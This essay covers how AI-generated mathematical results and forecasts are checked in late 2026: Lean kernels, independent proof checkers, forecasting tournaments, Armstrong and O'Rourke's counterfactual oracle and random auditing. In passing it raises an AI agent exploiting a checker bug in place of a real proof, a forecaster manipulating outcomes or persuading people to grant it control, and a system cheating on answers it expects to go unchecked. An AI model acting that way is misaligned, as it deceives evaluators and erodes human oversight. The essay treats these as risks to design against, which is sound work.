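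On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that the release consisted of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code, with no paper. The code is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Reading it at one line a second, day and night, would take a person more than six months.

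Lean relies on a small program called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why. Even an evaluation simulator trained only to produce proofs the kernel accepts would have to produce valid ones, unless it found a bug.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intend. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a formal version that looks right but is false because it allows the numbers to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempted proof. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove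 would be more dangerous. If the statement required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, it would be trivially true because no number meets that condition. Lean would then accept a very short proof labelled "Fermat's Last Theorem" that did not prove the actual theorem.

This danger was small for the Riemann hypothesis because the formal statement was written before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's argument. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how the statement became part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, where experts in Lean and number theory vetted it.

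### How outsiders checked the proof

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof file. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. The checkers read an exported copy with no runnable code, so nothing malicious in the original could interfere with them.

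One checker would not have been enough, because a kernel can have bugs. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being told to, but he had built a new checker, con-leche, partly in response to this worry. It comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is consistent.

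*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof about it under Breitner's close supervision. An AI from the company that produced the Riemann proof therefore helped build one of the programs that checked it. That would be a serious weakness if con-leche were the only checker, but the official kernel and checkers from other developers gave the same result.

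Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks on servers at the University of Waterloo. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axioms matter because Lean lets an author add new ones, and the kernel would accept a proof that assumed its own conclusion as an axiom. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version rewritten with Claude in about 76,000 lines. Six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run.

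Mathematicians had this answer before they had an explanation. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. An evaluator can therefore verify an answer without following the reasoning, unlike a human referee or a debate judge.

### When the statement is hard to read

The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state in Lean, given what Mathlib already contains, but other theorems need far more. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena reports not having met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. The best evidence that the definitions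 are right is that the proof works, since a wrong entry in the list would probably make the theorem false and therefore unprovable.

A reader can also mistake which theorem the computer has checked. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. In about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code proved more, but someone who saw a proof and a file marked as checked might easily assume that it did.

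### An answer that experts would have marked wrong

Many researchers expected the wrong answer to another old problem, how much work it takes to multiply two large matrices, or tables of numbers. The textbook method takes about n³ multiplications for matrices with n rows and n columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. When his method is applied repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix, doubling n multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, so the work grows as n to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Researchers write ω for the lowest exponent that any method can approach. It can't be below 2, because the result has n² entries to fill in.

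By 2024 the best known exponent for matrix multiplication was about 2.371, and many people thought the true value was 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues expressing "extreme confidence" in this, though he saw no strong argument for it. The computer scientist Chris Umans said in Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) that he wanted the exponent to be 2 "because it's beautiful". Strassen disagreed, saying no five times in a row when Virginia Vassilevska Williams asked him whether 2 was possible.

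In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is exactly 9/4. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices would then take about 5.6 million operations, compared with 1 billion for the textbook method and 1 million if ω had been 2. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) soon gave an independent proof that constructs the algorithm explicitly.

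The November paper proves that no method can do better. Maier (2026) outlines the proof by contradiction in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. A faster algorithm would make it possible to keep compressing certain networks that test whether the items in a list are all different. But the November paper proves, using companion papers, that such networks can't shrink below a certain size.

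An evaluator in 2025 who asked AI systems for the value of ω and graded the answers by majority expert opinion would have marked 2 correct and 9/4 wrong. An evaluation simulator would have answered 2, and so would a system that reported what well-informed people believed. Scoring answers by how well they predict other participants' answers would have helped only if some participants already had reason to suspect 9/4.

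The formal statement is close to the paper's main theorem but leaves out division, which the paper allows. Strassen showed in 1973 that division makes no difference to the exponent over infinite fields such as the real numbers. When Maier wrote on 30 November, nobody had reported an independent check of the Lean proof. By 5 December, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) had rebuilt the proof, and two checkers had accepted it.

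### Letting events settle the answer

Evaluators can check a forecast without a formal proof by recording it and comparing it with what later happens. Because forecasts are usually probabilities, the comparison needs a scoring rule that rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. A common one is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely, and says so, expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Claiming to be certain of rain would raise the expected score to 0.30.

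Here the evaluator's beliefs don't affect the score, so a system gains nothing by predicting them. But a forecast that people read can change the outcome. If a system predicts that a company will do well, investors may buy its shares and make the prediction come true. A powerful system rewarded for accuracy might learn to choose answers that bring about easily predicted outcomes, or that persuade people to give it more control.

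Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to remove this incentive, the counterfactual oracle. An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. On a small, random share of occasions, which they call erasures, nobody ever sees its answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. On all other occasions the oracle gets a reward of zero and is shut down, and only then do people read the answer. If F is the quantity to predict, o the oracle's answer and S the scoring rule, then

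reward = S(F, o) if the answer is erased, and 0 otherwise.

The oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. Its best strategy is to report the expected value of F in the case where nobody sees the forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. One company made a profit of 6 if nobody saw its forecast. If people saw the forecast, the profit was 4.2 (70% of 6) plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned to forecast 6, which was right when the forecast was hidden but too low when it was published, since the profit then rose to 7.8. A system rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would have learned to forecast 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That forecast would have been accurate, but publishing it would have caused most of the extra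 profit it predicted.

The design resembles a test with secretly known answers, except that the answers to erase are chosen at random, so a simulator can't tell from a question's content whether its answer was erased.

Feedback is rare with this method. With a 1% chance of erasure, people must ask about 100 questions to get one score. They also can't put an erased question to a second oracle and read its reply, because the first oracle may take that into account, and its answer would then no longer describe a world without forecasts. The automatic system also needs a real outcome to score the answer against. For the oracle to learn whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to try the treatment even when the oracle's answer has been erased.

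### How well AI systems forecast

AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people on tournament questions. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, on a scale where zero means the teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better forecasters, though four of them individually beat every bot.

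The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. On ForecastBench, its benchmark of real-world questions, AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but he has since changed his mind (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). He now works with an AI forecasting company, but the tournament results support his new view.

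These results cover questions whose answers become known within weeks or months. Forecasts of rare events need much longer records to check. Suppose a system gives each of 100 unrelated accidents a 1% chance. If it is right, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens. If the true risk is three times as high, that chance is still 5%, so 100 forecasts without an accident are only moderate evidence that the risk is 1% rather than 3%. Nobody can collect such a record for a danger that might arise only once.

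We also never observe what would have happened otherwise. A patient who takes a drug and recovers might have recovered without it. A randomised trial can estimate the drug's average effect by comparing two groups, but it can't show whether this patient would have recovered anyway. Many of the questions people most want to ask an AI adviser, such as whether a policy prevented a war, depend on what would have happened otherwise.

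Simulated worlds remove both obstacles. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused simulations such as an open-source version of SimCity, gave 24 language models a written report on the state of each world, and asked what would happen next. They then ran each world forward 1,000 times with different random events, so they could score forecasts against probabilities instead of a single outcome. If a fire broke out in 20 of the runs, for example, its true probability was about 2%. They also ran the same simulated epidemic with and without a vaccine.

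The models overestimated rare disasters in the city simulations. The true probabilities averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. For strategy game events that were neither near-certain nor very unlikely, no model's forecasts were better than those based only on how often similar events had happened in other games. The models mostly ran at their lowest reasoning settings, so these results may understate how well they can forecast.

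### Questions with neither a proof nor a date

Neither method works for most questions. Nobody knows how to write "this explanation of the disease is right" as a statement in Lean, or which event would settle whether a plan for controlling a more capable AI system is sound. Lean also can't check an answer without a proof. If a system in 2025 had answered "9/4" without one, the evaluator still would not have known whether the answer was right, and a failure to find a proof would not have shown that it was wrong.

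*UQ*, a benchmark released by Fan Nie, Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues in 2025, tests language models on 500 unanswered questions from the Stack Exchange websites. As there is no answer key, other language models screen the candidate answers, and human reviewers examine those that pass. The best model passed the screen on 15% of the questions, and reviewers confirmed that some of these answers were correct. Such a test can't favour a model that has memorised the answers. But its designers can measure the screen's accuracy only on questions that already have answers, and a persuasive wrong answer might get past both the screen and the reviewers.

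### From verified answers to unverified ones

After the proofs of November 2026, Aaronson adopted the working assumption that any proof published by OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless there is information to the contrary, because the companies had a record of backing up their claims with Lean code. This is a sensible assumption about mathematics from those two companies. How far the same reasoning extends depends on how they built that record.

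A record of machine-checked proofs may be weak evidence of how reliable the system that wrote them is. Suppose a system writes 1,000 proofs, of which 100 are valid, and its developers publish only the 100 that Lean accepts. The published record is perfect because Lean filtered out the invalid proofs, but an unchecked proof from the same system has only a 10% chance of being right. Roughly 400 of OpenAI's October papers came without Lean code, so they provide some direct evidence about unchecked proofs. OpenAI has withdrawn three of these because of a sign error. That is less than 1%, but there may be other errors that nobody has found.

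A forecasting record is better evidence in this respect, provided someone scores every forecast, including the bad ones. It still covers only the kinds of question in the tournament. Lee and colleagues found that models that did well in their simulated worlds also tended to do well in Metaculus's tournaments, with a rank correlation of 0.90. So the models' ranking carried over to unfamiliar questions, but their accuracy did not, since all 24 did worse than a simple average in the same study's strategy game.

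Skill at scientific reasoning doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5.4, which was asked whether any AI system would score above 90% on a coding leaderboard by June 2025. It found evidence of scores around 85%, reasoned that progress was fast, and answered yes. The paper classifies this as overconfident extrapolation.

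An evaluator can get firmer evidence by waiting until the system has given its answers and then choosing at random which ones to check. Suppose a system writes 10,000 proofs in ordinary prose, and the evaluator picks 300 at random and pays to have them translated into Lean. If all 300 hold up, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the 10,000 are wrong, even if the system would have cheated on any proofs it could predict would go unchecked. The evaluator could audit slow forecasts in the same way, by picking a random sample and waiting for the outcomes. But this method only covers answers that somebody could check, even if checking them is expensive. Nobody can check claims about what would have happened without a certain policy, so the evaluator has to leave them out of the draw, and the 1% bound doesn't cover them.
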